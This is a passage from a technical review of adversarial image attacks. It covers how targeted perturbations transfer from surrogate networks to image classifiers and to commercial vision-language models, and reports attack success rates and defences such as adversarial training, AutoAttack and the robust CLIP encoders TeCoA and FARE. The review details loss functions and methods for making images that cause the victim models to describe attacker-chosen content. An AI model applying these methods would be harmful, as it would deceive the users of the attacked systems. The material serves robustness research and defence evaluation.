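Each network recognised the anemone fish within a region around the original photograph, and the edges of these regions nearly coincided. An untargeted attack only has to move the picture outside a network's region, so one that succeeded against one network usually succeeded against the others too.

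The labels beyond the edge differed between networks. The three ResNets, which share a design, all gave "orange" as their first wrong label along VGG-16's gradient, but even they disagreed further out. No network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere in the slice, so most targets didn't occur there. Even if a targeted attack gets its chosen label from the surrogate, the victim may give the same image a different label.

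The gradients of different networks were also almost perpendicular, so the most efficient direction for attacking one network has little effect on another.

### Several surrogates at once

An attack on several networks has to find a place where their regions for the chosen label overlap. Liu and colleagues looked for one by raising the average probability that four surrogates gave to the target. With $p_i$ for the probabilities of surrogate $i$, the attack solves:

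$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(t \mid x+\delta)\Big)$$

The average can be high even if one surrogate gives the target a low probability. If three surrogates give the target a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29. The attack also gets almost no gradient for changing the fourth surrogate's prediction, because a probability near zero hardly responds to small changes in the scores. This may be why individual surrogates classified the altered pictures as the target in only 63% to 99% of cases.

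Pictures made with several surrogates reached the chosen label on the unseen network far more often than pictures made with one. Their changes were also larger, about 30 levels compared with 23, but larger changes alone hadn't helped earlier, so the additional surrogates probably made the difference. Similarity between surrogate and victim mattered too. When the victim was a ResNet, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, and the chosen label transferred in 38% to 46% of cases, compared with 24% when the victim was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet.

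Liu and colleagues also submitted their pictures to Clarifai, a commercial classifier with its own list of labels. By their subjective judgement, 2% of the targeted pictures made with one surrogate and 18% of those made with four got labels close to the target. For example, Clarifai labelled a photograph of rose hips aimed at "stupa" (a Buddhist monument) as "Buddha" and "temple". Far more of the targeted pictures, 57% with one surrogate and 76% with four, got labels unrelated to the original content.

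### Labels or features?

In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) kept to a single surrogate but changed the loss. Like Sabour and colleagues, they moved a picture's features at one layer towards those of a target image. They reasoned that networks trained on similar data learn similar features, so a change to the features should carry over better than a change to one network's label scores.

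They compared feature matching with the label-guided attack that won a 2017 competition, and gave both attacks a budget of 0.07 (about 18/255) and ten steps. The victim was always a ResNet-50. The feature-matching results are for the layer that transferred best.

| Pictures and surrogate | Goal | Label loss | Feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Chosen label | 42.5% | 75.1% |
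| | Any error | 84.1% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | Chosen label | 37.7% | 55.6% |
| | Any error | 76.2% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Chosen label | 2.25% | 2.57% |
| | Any error | 47.8% | 80.6% |

Matching features made attacks much more likely to produce the chosen label on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but on ImageNet it only made errors in general more likely. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the ImageNet network, in which no layer separated the classes well. Moving an image's features towards those of one fire truck therefore didn't necessarily move them into a large region of fire trucks.

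Their figures also suggest a simpler problem, which is that the attack usually failed even on the surrogate. Of the ImageNet pictures that reached the target class on the surrogate, 8.63% also reached it on the victim. Since only 2.57% of all pictures reached it on the victim, at most 30% can have reached it on the surrogate. Sabour and colleagues' slower method had reached the target class for 95% of pairs on the network it attacked directly.

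Ten steps may have been too few. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued in *On Success and Simplicity* that targeted transfer had a reputation for being very difficult mainly because researchers across the field stopped their attacks after a few steps. According to them, a simple attack run for long enough transfers chosen labels surprisingly well. Unlike the leading methods, it does not require training a separate model for each target class.

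They also recommended a simpler loss, which just raises the target's score:

$$\max_{\delta}\; z_t(x+\delta)$$

Under cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the target's score has size 1 minus the target's probability, so it fades as the surrogate's probability for the target approaches 1. Attacks that add up gradients over many steps without rescaling them then give the late steps almost no weight. If the attack maximizes the target's score directly, the gradient on that score is always 1, so the attack keeps increasing the target's lead over the other classes. With a larger lead on the surrogate, the attack can still succeed when the victim's scores differ more from the surrogate's.

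Later results support both sides in part. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports targeted transfer between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, the same two ImageNet architectures that Inkawhich and colleagues used. Ordinary cross-entropy reached the chosen label in 19.0% of cases, compared with 2.25% in 2019. The two tests were set up differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more steps, but it shows that a label loss can succeed far more often than it did in the earlier test.

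Features were useful as a second stage. When the paper's method refined the finished pictures using the surrogate's features, the rate rose from 19.0% to 50.7%. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, a less similar network, it rose from 3.9% to 13.6%. Refinement also improved the rate for attacks that had used the simple score loss, raising it by about ten percent on an easy pair of networks and nearly doubling it on a hard one.

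Combining the two kinds of loss in a single stage worked less well. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a term that makes the surrogate's features for the whole altered picture resemble those for a part of it. The gain was modest when the main loss was the target's score. According to the paper, this is because the score can grow without limit and soon dominates the added term, a cosine similarity that can't exceed 1.

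The number of possible outputs may matter as much as the loss. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), a paper on speech recognition, proposes that attacks with more precise targets are less likely to transfer. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, while there are about 10²⁶ sequences of five English words. The fall from 75.1% on CIFAR-10 to 2.57% on ImageNet fits this idea, though the networks were also less accurate on ImageNet.

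In the VisInject tests, attacks that tried to make a vision-language model output an exact sentence almost never transferred to other models. Most recent attacks on these models have a less precise target and only need the model to describe roughly the same subject as the target image.

### Making a target image transfer

Like AttackVLM in 2023, these attacks move the altered picture's embedding towards that of a target image. They differ in how they avoid exploiting quirks of the surrogate.

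M-Attack does this with random crops. At every step it cuts out a random part of the altered picture, enlarges it and compares its embedding with that of the target image, which it also crops. With $A$ and $B$ for the two random crops, it solves:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{A,B}\Big[\cos\big(E(A(x+\delta)),\, E(B(x_t))\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the source image shows a husky and the target image a fire truck. An attack that uses only the whole picture can scatter small changes that resemble a fire truck to this encoder when they fall on the right patches. Each crop shifts and enlarges the changes, so they fall on different patches. To succeed on most crops, the attack has to put recognisable parts of a fire truck into many areas of the picture. A victim model that divides the picture differently should also recognise those parts.

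Jia and colleagues' FOA-Attack keeps the crops but also compares the embeddings of individual patches, which preserve more local detail. The difficulty is that corresponding patches are rarely in the same place. FOA-Attack therefore uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest overall way to pair two sets of items. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are patch embeddings of the altered picture and the target image, the pairing solves:

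$$\min_{\pi}\; \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\,\big(1-\cos(a_i, b_j)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is how much of patch $i$ the method pairs with patch $j$, and each patch has a fixed total to give or receive. Take two patches on each side with these costs:

| | Target's left patch | Target's right patch |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered picture's left patch** | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| **Altered picture's right patch** | 0.3 | 0.9 |

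Pairing by position gives a total distance of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, while pairing crosswise gives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The attack then improves the crosswise matches, which are already close, instead of forcing the truck's wheels into the same corner as in the target image. FOA-Attack also adjusts each surrogate's weight as it runs.

MPCAttack, by Li and colleagues, combines surrogate models that were trained in different ways. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, InternVL3-1B is a small vision-language model, and DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels or text. A change that relies on a quirk of caption training, for example, should fail on DINOv2, so the attack should keep only changes that affect all three models.

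MPCAttack scales the three embeddings to length 1 and joins them into one long list. The cosine similarity of two such lists is just the average of the three separate ones:

$$\cos(z, z_t) = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\cos(z^{c}, z^{c}_t) + \cos(z^{m}, z^{m}_t) + \cos(z^{v}, z^{v}_t)\big)$$

A contrastive loss, like the one AnyAttack uses in training, then moves the combined embedding closer to the target image's embedding and further from the source image's.

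The choice of surrogates explains much of MPCAttack's advantage. On four open models, FOA-Attack averaged 48.6% targeted success and MPCAttack 63.3%. When Li and colleagues gave FOA-Attack the same mixture of surrogates, its average rose to 58.1%, closing about two thirds of the gap. M-Attack's average also rose, from 44.1% to 51.6%.

Nie and colleagues' O-Attack uses several late layers of three surrogate CLIP encoders, so it relies less on quirks of the last layer. It also switches off random parts of the encoders at each step, so the attack can't depend on any particular connection.

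Finally, O-Attack rewards agreement. It collects the similarity scores from all surrogates and crops, then maximises their mean minus a penalty on their variance:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mu(\delta) - \lambda\,\sigma^2(\delta)$$

Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates have the same mean as 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, but a variance of 0.08 instead of 0. O-Attack ranks the second set higher because an attack that has failed on one surrogate is more likely to fail on an unseen model.

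Nie and colleagues tested these parts on six commercial models. M-Attack, with the same three surrogates, averaged 39.7%. The complete O-Attack averaged 81.4%, compared with 71.2% without the random switching and 59.8% with only the agreement loss. With just one surrogate, O-Attack still reached 60.0%, whereas Liu and colleagues' chosen labels had transferred from one classifier at most 4% of the time.

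*Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes PRAF-Attack, which also uses layers before the last. It picks layers whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the final layer's, which suggests they serve the same goal. For the patches, it replaces optimal transport with a rule that needs less computation: it compares patches in the same position and ignores the worst matches. It also starts with a coarse version of the target image and sharpens it in stages, so the attack settles the main content before the texture.

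In a test on 100 pairs of pictures and five models, removing the layers had the largest effect, lowering average success from 81.4% to 62.8%, while removing either of the other two parts lowered it by about 4 to 5 points. The results of O-Attack and PRAF-Attack thus support a conclusion close to that of Inkawhich and colleagues, that features from inside the network can transfer better than its final output.

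### The same pictures under two rules

Li and colleagues report both goals for each closed model they attacked with MPCAttack, using a budget of 16/255:

| Victim | Chosen content | Source content lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.9% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.2% | 66.7% |

Both columns probably come from the same altered pictures. Li and colleagues don't say so explicitly, but they describe a single attack that moves a picture toward the target and away from the source at the same time. They then have a judge compare the model's description of the altered picture separately with its descriptions of the source and the target. They also give untargeted scores for M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which are targeted methods.

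If the pictures are the same, 11% to 12% of them made GPT-5 stop describing the source without describing the target. The share for Claude 3.5 was at least 58%, though part of that may only reflect how much its descriptions vary anyway.

The two goals also compete for the same perturbation budget. When Li and colleagues shifted the weight of their loss from approaching the target to leaving the source, untargeted success on the open model Qwen2.5-VL rose from 83.6% to 90.3%, while targeted success fell from 31.7% to 11.9%.

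Still, aiming at a target is a good way to stop a model from recognizing what the original picture shows. The targeted M-Attack averaged 78.7% untargeted success on the four closed models, compared with 49.0% for the untargeted X-Transfer, though X-Transfer is at a disadvantage because it uses one pattern for every picture.

### Results on newer models

Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack on ten more recent commercial models, several of which also have public weights. The table lists the exact versions from their appendix with targeted success rates. The last column covers only the six models they tested at the smaller budget.

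| Victim | MPCAttack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 77.2% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 81.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 77.6% | 80.9% | 53% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (4.3 in the results) | 66.3% | 85.7% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 77.7% | 83.2% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.2% | 79.7% | 25% |
| MiniMax M3 | 45.5% | 64.6% | |
| GLM-4.6V | 81.6% | 84.7% | |
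| MiMo-V2.5 | 53.6% | 62.3% | |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 47.2% | 70.6% | |
| **Average of ten** | 64.6% | 77.1% | |
| **Average of the first six** | 69.7% | 81.4% | 47.7% |

The Claude and Gemini figures are for small or mid-sized models in those families, so they may not hold for the largest ones. The scores at 8/255 are all whole numbers, which suggests that they come from about 100 pictures instead of 1,000. If so, each could easily be off by five points or more, but the drop from 81.4% to 47.7% is much too large to be due to chance.

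Wang, Ma and colleagues tested PRAF-Attack on three of the same model families. Nobody has compared it directly with O-Attack, but both teams also ran MPCAttack:

| Victim | MPCAttack, then O-Attack | MPCAttack, then PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5%, 77.2% | 38.3%, 60.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 77.6%, 80.9% | 62.5%, 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 76.7%, 81.6% | 67.1%, 69.2% |

O-Attack has higher success rates than PRAF-Attack, but MPCAttack also did better in Nie and colleagues' test, so their test was probably easier. O-Attack's lead over MPCAttack is larger than PRAF-Attack's on GPT-5.4 and slightly larger on Claude, but PRAF-Attack's lead is larger on Gemini.

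Newer models are not consistently harder to attack. In Wang, Ma and colleagues' test, PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4, but rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Comparing generations across different papers is riskier because the set-up alone can change the success rate by 44 points. On the same open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MPCAttack succeeded in 32.5% of cases in Li and colleagues' test and 76.5% in Wang, Ma and colleagues' test. The set-up may therefore explain much of the difference between MPCAttack's 8.2% success rate on Claude 3.5 and its 67% to 77% on Claude 4.6.

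More reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.5. O-Attack succeeded on 64% of pictures without reasoning and on 70% with high-effort reasoning. Nie and colleagues suggest that reasoning can amplify the error, but the six-point difference could be chance if this test was also small. Reasoning happens after the encoder has turned the picture into embeddings, so the model has little correct information to reason from if those embeddings already represent the wrong scene.

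The altered pictures also make models less accurate on specific questions. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about the source images, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 16.1% under O-Attack. M-Attack was less effective by this measure of untargeted success, lowering accuracy to 29.3%.

### Is the target visible in the picture?

A budget of 16/255 allows only a small change to each pixel, but O-Attack uses much of it on nearly every pixel. Nie and colleagues measured an average change in pixel value of 3.7% of the full range, or about nine levels. At a budget of 8/255, the average is still nearly six levels. They compare visibility by the size of these changes, but we can't tell from size alone whether people would notice them.

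The pattern of the changes also matters. When Nie and colleagues amplified O-Attack's perturbations, they saw contours of the target's objects that were cleaner than those from earlier attacks. The attack seems to draw a faint version of the target over the source. If so, a model that reports the target is partly describing something in the image, even if a person would ignore it.

Some of the models' answers support this reading. Gemini 3.1 described a picture of a toy fire engine, altered to look like geese on water, as a surreal composite of a duck and a toy-like structure. Seed 2.0 described an altered picture of a marina as distorted and glitched. Both descriptions reflected the manipulation, but many other models described the same pictures as ordinary scenes.

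This objection is much weaker at smaller budgets, where a faint drawing is harder to see. The 47.7% at 8/255 is therefore better evidence of a genuine failure than the 81.4% at 16/255. A test with human viewers at both budgets would help settle the question.

### How much does the judge forgive?

The targeted rates also depend on a judge that ignores detail. Many answers about the altered fire engine mentioned geese beside a colourful dock, combining the target's birds with the source's colours. When a motorboat was altered to resemble sheep in a field, several models described sheep in a red vehicle, sometimes with the boat's Yamaha logo. Such answers can count as targeted successes if the judge rates their main subject as the same as the target's.

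O-Attack averaged a similarity of 0.648 to the target descriptions across the ten models, which on the judge's scale means the same subject with missing details or a different perspective. At the strictest thresholds, its success rate approached zero on many models.

However, Chain of Attack averaged 0.6% in the same test with the same threshold, so lenient judging alone can't explain the high rates. The attacks with high rates must really move the model's answer towards the target, though the answer may fall well short of a full description of it.

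### Do the victims share CLIP's weaknesses?

All of these attacks use CLIP encoders as surrogates, and many vision-language models use CLIP or similarly trained encoders. Removing CLIP from MPCAttack lowered its success more than removing either of the other kinds of surrogate. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between CLIP's embeddings and those of the victims' encoders. A high success rate may therefore show that the victims resemble some of the surrogates, much as Liu and colleagues' chosen labels transferred best to ResNets.

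The differences between victims are consistent with this. O-Attack succeeded on 95.5% of pictures against LLaVA-1.6, which belongs to a family of models built on CLIP, but on only 49.2% against Seed 2.0 Lite. Among the open models in Li and colleagues' test, MPCAttack did best against InternVL3-8B, at 88.7%, and one of the attack's surrogates was the smaller InternVL3-1B.

For most closed models, outsiders don't know which encoder the developers used or how they trained it. The 77.1% average shows that an attacker doesn't need this information to produce chosen content. It doesn't show whether the same attack would work on an encoder with a very different design and training, because outsiders can't tell how many of the ten victims have such an encoder.

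## Which attacks should a defender test and train against?

A targeted attack that fools a classifier also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so a classifier that withstands all untargeted attacks within a budget withstands all targeted ones too. Robustness to untargeted attacks is therefore the stronger claim for a defence, even though an attack shows more when it reaches a chosen target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends evaluating attacks in the targeted setting because it is more meaningful, but adds that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

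Some defenders only need the weaker claim. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a malware detector, whose owner cares about malicious programs that pass as harmless but perhaps not about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The owner of a phone with a face lock worries more about impersonation than dodging. A defender who makes the weaker claim has to say so, and Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state which kind of attack they used.

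### The case of adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained an ImageNet classifier on both unaltered pictures and adversarial examples. They also penalised any difference between the logits (scores) the network gave a picture and its altered version. The network was 27.9% accurate under their white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for a similar network trained without the penalty.

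All of these attacks were targeted, in both training and testing. Kannan and colleagues chose targeted attacks because an untargeted one may only make the model mistake one breed of dog for another. The attacks aimed at a random class or the least likely one and took at most ten steps of up to 2/255 each. Ten such steps can move a pixel by at most 20 levels, so a pixel that starts at one end of the allowed range can't reach the other end, 32 levels away.

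A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released network again with up to 1,000 steps:

| Test at 16/255 | Correct class | Attacker's chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, at most 10 steps (Kannan and colleagues) | 27.9% | (Not reported) |
| Targeted, up to 1,000 steps (Engstrom and colleagues) | 0.6% | 98.6% |
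| Untargeted, up to 1,000 steps (Engstrom and colleagues) | 0.1% | (No chosen class) |

The defence failed even against targeted attacks, so the main fault in the original test was using too few steps, not the choice of goal. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual pictures and found that it was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps to succeed. The training had made errors slower to find but hadn't removed them. But Kannan's team replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released, so the retest doesn't directly refute the 27.9%.

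Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for this problem by doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too low.

### Finding any error by aiming at each one

Even a tester who only cares about untargeted errors can benefit from targeted attacks. Suppose an attacker can change a single number $d$, anywhere from −1 to 1, and the scores of a husky picture respond like this:

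$$z_{\text{malamute}} - z_{\text{husky}} = -0.5 + 0.4d \qquad\qquad z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{husky}} = -0.5 - 0.7d$$

"Malamute" can never win, because its gap is still −0.1 at $d = 1$, but "cat" wins by 0.2 at $d = -1$. An untargeted attack with the margin loss increases the gap of whichever wrong label is ahead. If it starts with $d$ above 0, that label is "malamute", so the attack moves to $d = 1$ and gets stuck. If it starts below 0, the label is "cat", and the attack finds the error. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time, while one targeted attack on each wrong label always succeeds.

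*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of this kind to explain its MultiTargeted attack. The attack takes each wrong label $t$ in turn and maximises $z_t - z_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Any error counts as a success, so the attack doesn't have to make $t$ the top label. In the earlier example with three groups of pixels, an attack aimed at "cat" ended at "malamute", which would count here even though it failed as a targeted attack.

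They proved that this attack always finds the best perturbation if the scores change linearly within the budget. Each difference between two scores is then linear too, so gradient steps can find its maximum. The margin loss takes the largest of several differences, so it can have several separate peaks. On a million random linear classifiers with three labels, an ordinary attack with two starts found 96.2% of the possible errors, but only 92.4% when just one wrong label could be reached within the budget. This matters for testing good defences, because they leave few wrong labels that an attack can reach.

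Adversarial training tends to make real networks nearly linear around each picture. With equal numbers of gradient steps, Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network for small colour photographs to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for a carefully tuned ordinary attack. The ordinary attack did slightly better on Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, which behaves less linearly. Such small differences can change a comparison between defences. On ImageNet, a network with extra layers for removing noise looked more robust than the same network without them under the ordinary attack, but about equally robust under the MultiTargeted attack.

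### What AutoAttack combines

Croce and Hein built both kinds of attack into AutoAttack, a standard test with fixed settings. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them causes an error:

- An untargeted form of PGD with cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size.
- The same method with a rescaled margin loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
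- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, aimed at the same number of labels.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries.

FAB is targeted partly because its untargeted form needs the gradient of every label's score at each step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 labels.

The targeted form of the rescaled margin attack found more errors than the untargeted form on 35 of 36 networks for colour photographs. For handwritten digits, the untargeted form usually did better. The table shows the accuracy of four of the networks under different attacks. Three classify small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, and the fourth classifies ImageNet pictures.

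| Network | Published accuracy under attack | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, rescaled margin | Nine targets, rescaled margin | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, second defence | 68.7% | 71.4% | 49.4% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-10, third defence | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | 33.4% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

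Changing the loss was enough to break the third defence, and adding targets made almost no difference. Comparing only the cross-entropy and targeted columns would wrongly suggest that only targeted attacks can break it. For the second defence, the new loss removed 22 points of accuracy and the targets removed another 12. Some of those 12 points may come from extra attempts, because the targeted attack had nine targets while the untargeted attack with the margin loss had five starts.

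Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks were less accurate than their original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten points. It is still a common test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses it and calls it a popular benchmark. But Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum, and its settings are fixed, so it can't adapt to a new defence. Carlini's group consider adapting the attack to the defence the most important part of a test. They assume the attacker knows how the defence works and designs an attack for it.

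Aiming at several targets also works for free text. To test how well models answer questions about pictures, *Robust CLIP* runs a series of untargeted attacks and then targeted ones, which try to make the model give particular wrong answers.

### Training as an attack and a correction

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training of the network. For each picture, an inner attack looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and an outer correction adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered picture:

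$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the network assigns "husky" a probability of 0.70 for a picture of a husky, and the inner attack finds a change to the picture that lowers this to 0.20. The loss rises from 0.36 to 1.61, and the correction changes the weights to raise the probability of "husky" for the altered picture. The next time the picture comes up, the attack starts again on the new weights, so it can search for any remaining weakness.

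Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. A single step guided by the true label can lead to label leaking, where the network learns to predict the label from the change itself. Engstrom's team criticise logit pairing for using a targeted inner attack, because lowering the loss for another label doesn't necessarily find the change that most raises the loss for the correct one. If the random target is "aeroplane", the network may never train on the small change that turns a husky into a malamute. Even so, the ImageNet networks that Gowal's team tested had some robustness to untargeted attacks after training only against random targets.

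### Labels or the original embedding?

CLIP's image encoder can be trained in the same way, with or without labels. Mao and colleagues' method TeCoA uses the ImageNet class names. Its inner attack pushes a picture's embedding away from the text for its class and towards the texts for other classes, and the correction moves it back. FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps the embedding of the altered picture close to the one that the original encoder gave the unaltered picture. With $E$ for the encoder in training, $E_0$ for a fixed copy of the original and $w_k$ for the text embedding of class $k$, the two methods solve:

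$$\text{TeCoA:}\quad \min_{E}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i}\; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(E(x_i+\delta_i),\,w_{y_i})}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(E(x_i+\delta_i),\,w_k)}}$$

$$\text{FARE:}\quad \min_{E}\sum_i \max_{\delta_i}\; \lVert E(x_i+\delta_i)-E_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

FARE's inner attack is thus an untargeted attack guided by the source image alone.

TeCoA only controls how embeddings relate to the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so other distinctions can get lost. Its loss also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length. If training changes an embedding from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its cosine similarity to every text stays the same, so TeCoA's loss doesn't change. But LLaVA's connecting layer uses the embedding's values, which have doubled. FARE's loss for the same change is 3² + 4² = 25, so FARE's training discourages the change.

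*Robust CLIP* also proves that a small distance in FARE's sense protects the similarity to any text $w$, including texts that played no part in training:

$$\big|\cos(E(x),w)-\cos(E_0(x),w)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\lVert E(x)-E_0(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert E_0(x)\rVert_2}$$

For example, if the original embedding has length 10 and the new one is at a distance of 1 from it, no similarity can change by more than 0.2.

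Both methods trained for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. The table shows how LLaVA-1.5-7B performed in 2024 with each encoder and the rest of the model unchanged. The budget used in training is in brackets, and all the attacks had a budget of 4/255. Captions were scored with CIDEr on COCO, and the questions come from VQAv2.

| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, untargeted attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, untargeted attack | Exact target sentence |
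|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% | 3.3% |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 0% |

No targeted attack succeeded against the models with encoders trained at 4/255, but untargeted attacks still removed 60% of the caption score. A defender who reported only the targeted results would have called these models fully robust. The targeted test was also small, with six sentences on 25 pictures.

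FARE lost less accuracy than TeCoA on unaltered pictures and was about as robust or better. When CLIP itself classified pictures, TeCoA's labels helped on ImageNet, whose classes they named. TeCoA kept 44.3% accuracy there under attack at 4/255, and FARE kept 33.3%. The labels did not help on 13 other collections, where TeCoA kept 31.9% under attack and FARE kept 32.4%. FARE was also more accurate on the unaltered pictures in those collections, at 61.1% compared with 54.2%.

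Text may still be a good guide for training in general. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a text-guided method that was 23.8 points more accurate than FARE under attack and 3.4 points less accurate without an attack. The comparison covers only classification, so it doesn't show how a vision-language model would perform with the encoder.

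TeCoA and FARE are still common baselines. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) compares its method with both, using training and test budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. Most transfer attacks on commercial models use a much larger budget of 16/255, so a good result at 2/255 is little evidence of robustness to them. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs similar training because it is also vulnerable to changes in the text.

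### Robust encoders in 2026

FARE's encoder can replace the original one in a finished model because it stays close to CLIP. In their June 2026 study, Malik and colleagues argue that this closeness limits how robust the encoder can become. They also tried encoders without this restriction and trained LLaVA-1.5 to work with each. The table gives averages over two collections of captions and four of questions. The untargeted attack is their stronger series, with a budget of 8/255.

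| Encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE (4/255) | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Adversarially trained on web images and their texts | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same encoder, with adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

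The encoder trained on web images and texts lost much less accuracy than FARE and was far more robust. Malik's team conclude that combining images with text matters, not only the amount of data. Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker, because the encoder trained only on ImageNet was smaller and saw far fewer images. Separating the two explanations would require training the same encoder on the same web images with and without the texts.

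Although the web-trained encoder largely stopped targeted attacks, untargeted ones at 8/255 still removed more than half of its caption score. FARE resisted targeted attacks less well than in 2024, even at 4/255, so the 0% from that year doesn't hold for every version of the encoder. The two tests used different target sentences, and Malik's team had retrained FARE for images 336 pixels on each side instead of 224. This gives the attacker 2.25 times as many pixels to change, which may explain part of the difference.

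Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy more on some tasks than on others. The drop was largest for reading text in pictures. FARE lowered accuracy on TextVQA from 42.9% to 31.0%, while the web-trained encoder lowered it only to 39.0%.

Adversarial training of the whole model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP encoder, it lowered the average caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.6% to 36.5%, and the model still failed almost completely under attack. The encoder's weights stayed fixed, so training couldn't repair the part that the inner attack exploited. The language model may have learned to rely less on pictures because the altered ones gave so little information about the right answer.

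### Tests that flatter a defence

Adversarial examples made on another model can make a defence look much better than it is. *Robust CLIP* tested LLaVA with the FARE encoder on images altered to attack OpenFlamingo, which used the original CLIP encoder. The caption score was 108.8, about what the model gets without an attack, whereas a direct attack with the same budget lowered it to 40.9. Carlini's group recommend testing transfer attacks from a model as similar as possible to the defended one, and checking that direct attacks do more damage.

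Malik's team also tried adding random noise to each picture before LLaVA processed it. This made LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder about as robust as versions with robust encoders, even when the attack averaged its gradients over many noisy copies. But they acknowledge that the benefit doesn't hold against attackers who have white-box access and fully adapt to the defence, so a defender can count on the noise only against attackers who know less.

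### Matching the test to the worry

A defender who worries that an attacker will make the model give a chosen false description should test against targeted attacks but doesn't have to train on them. TeCoA and FARE used only untargeted inner attacks in training, and they still stopped most or all of the targeted attacks in the 2024 test. Untargeted training is also more practical because nobody can list every false description in advance.

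A defender who doesn't know the task can guide attacks only with the source image. Once the defender knows some of the tasks, attacks guided by correct answers are worth adding.

| Worry | Goal to test | Guidance for the test | Guidance for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mistake | Untargeted | Correct labels, then likely wrong labels in turn; for free text, several correct captions or answers | Correct labels or captions |
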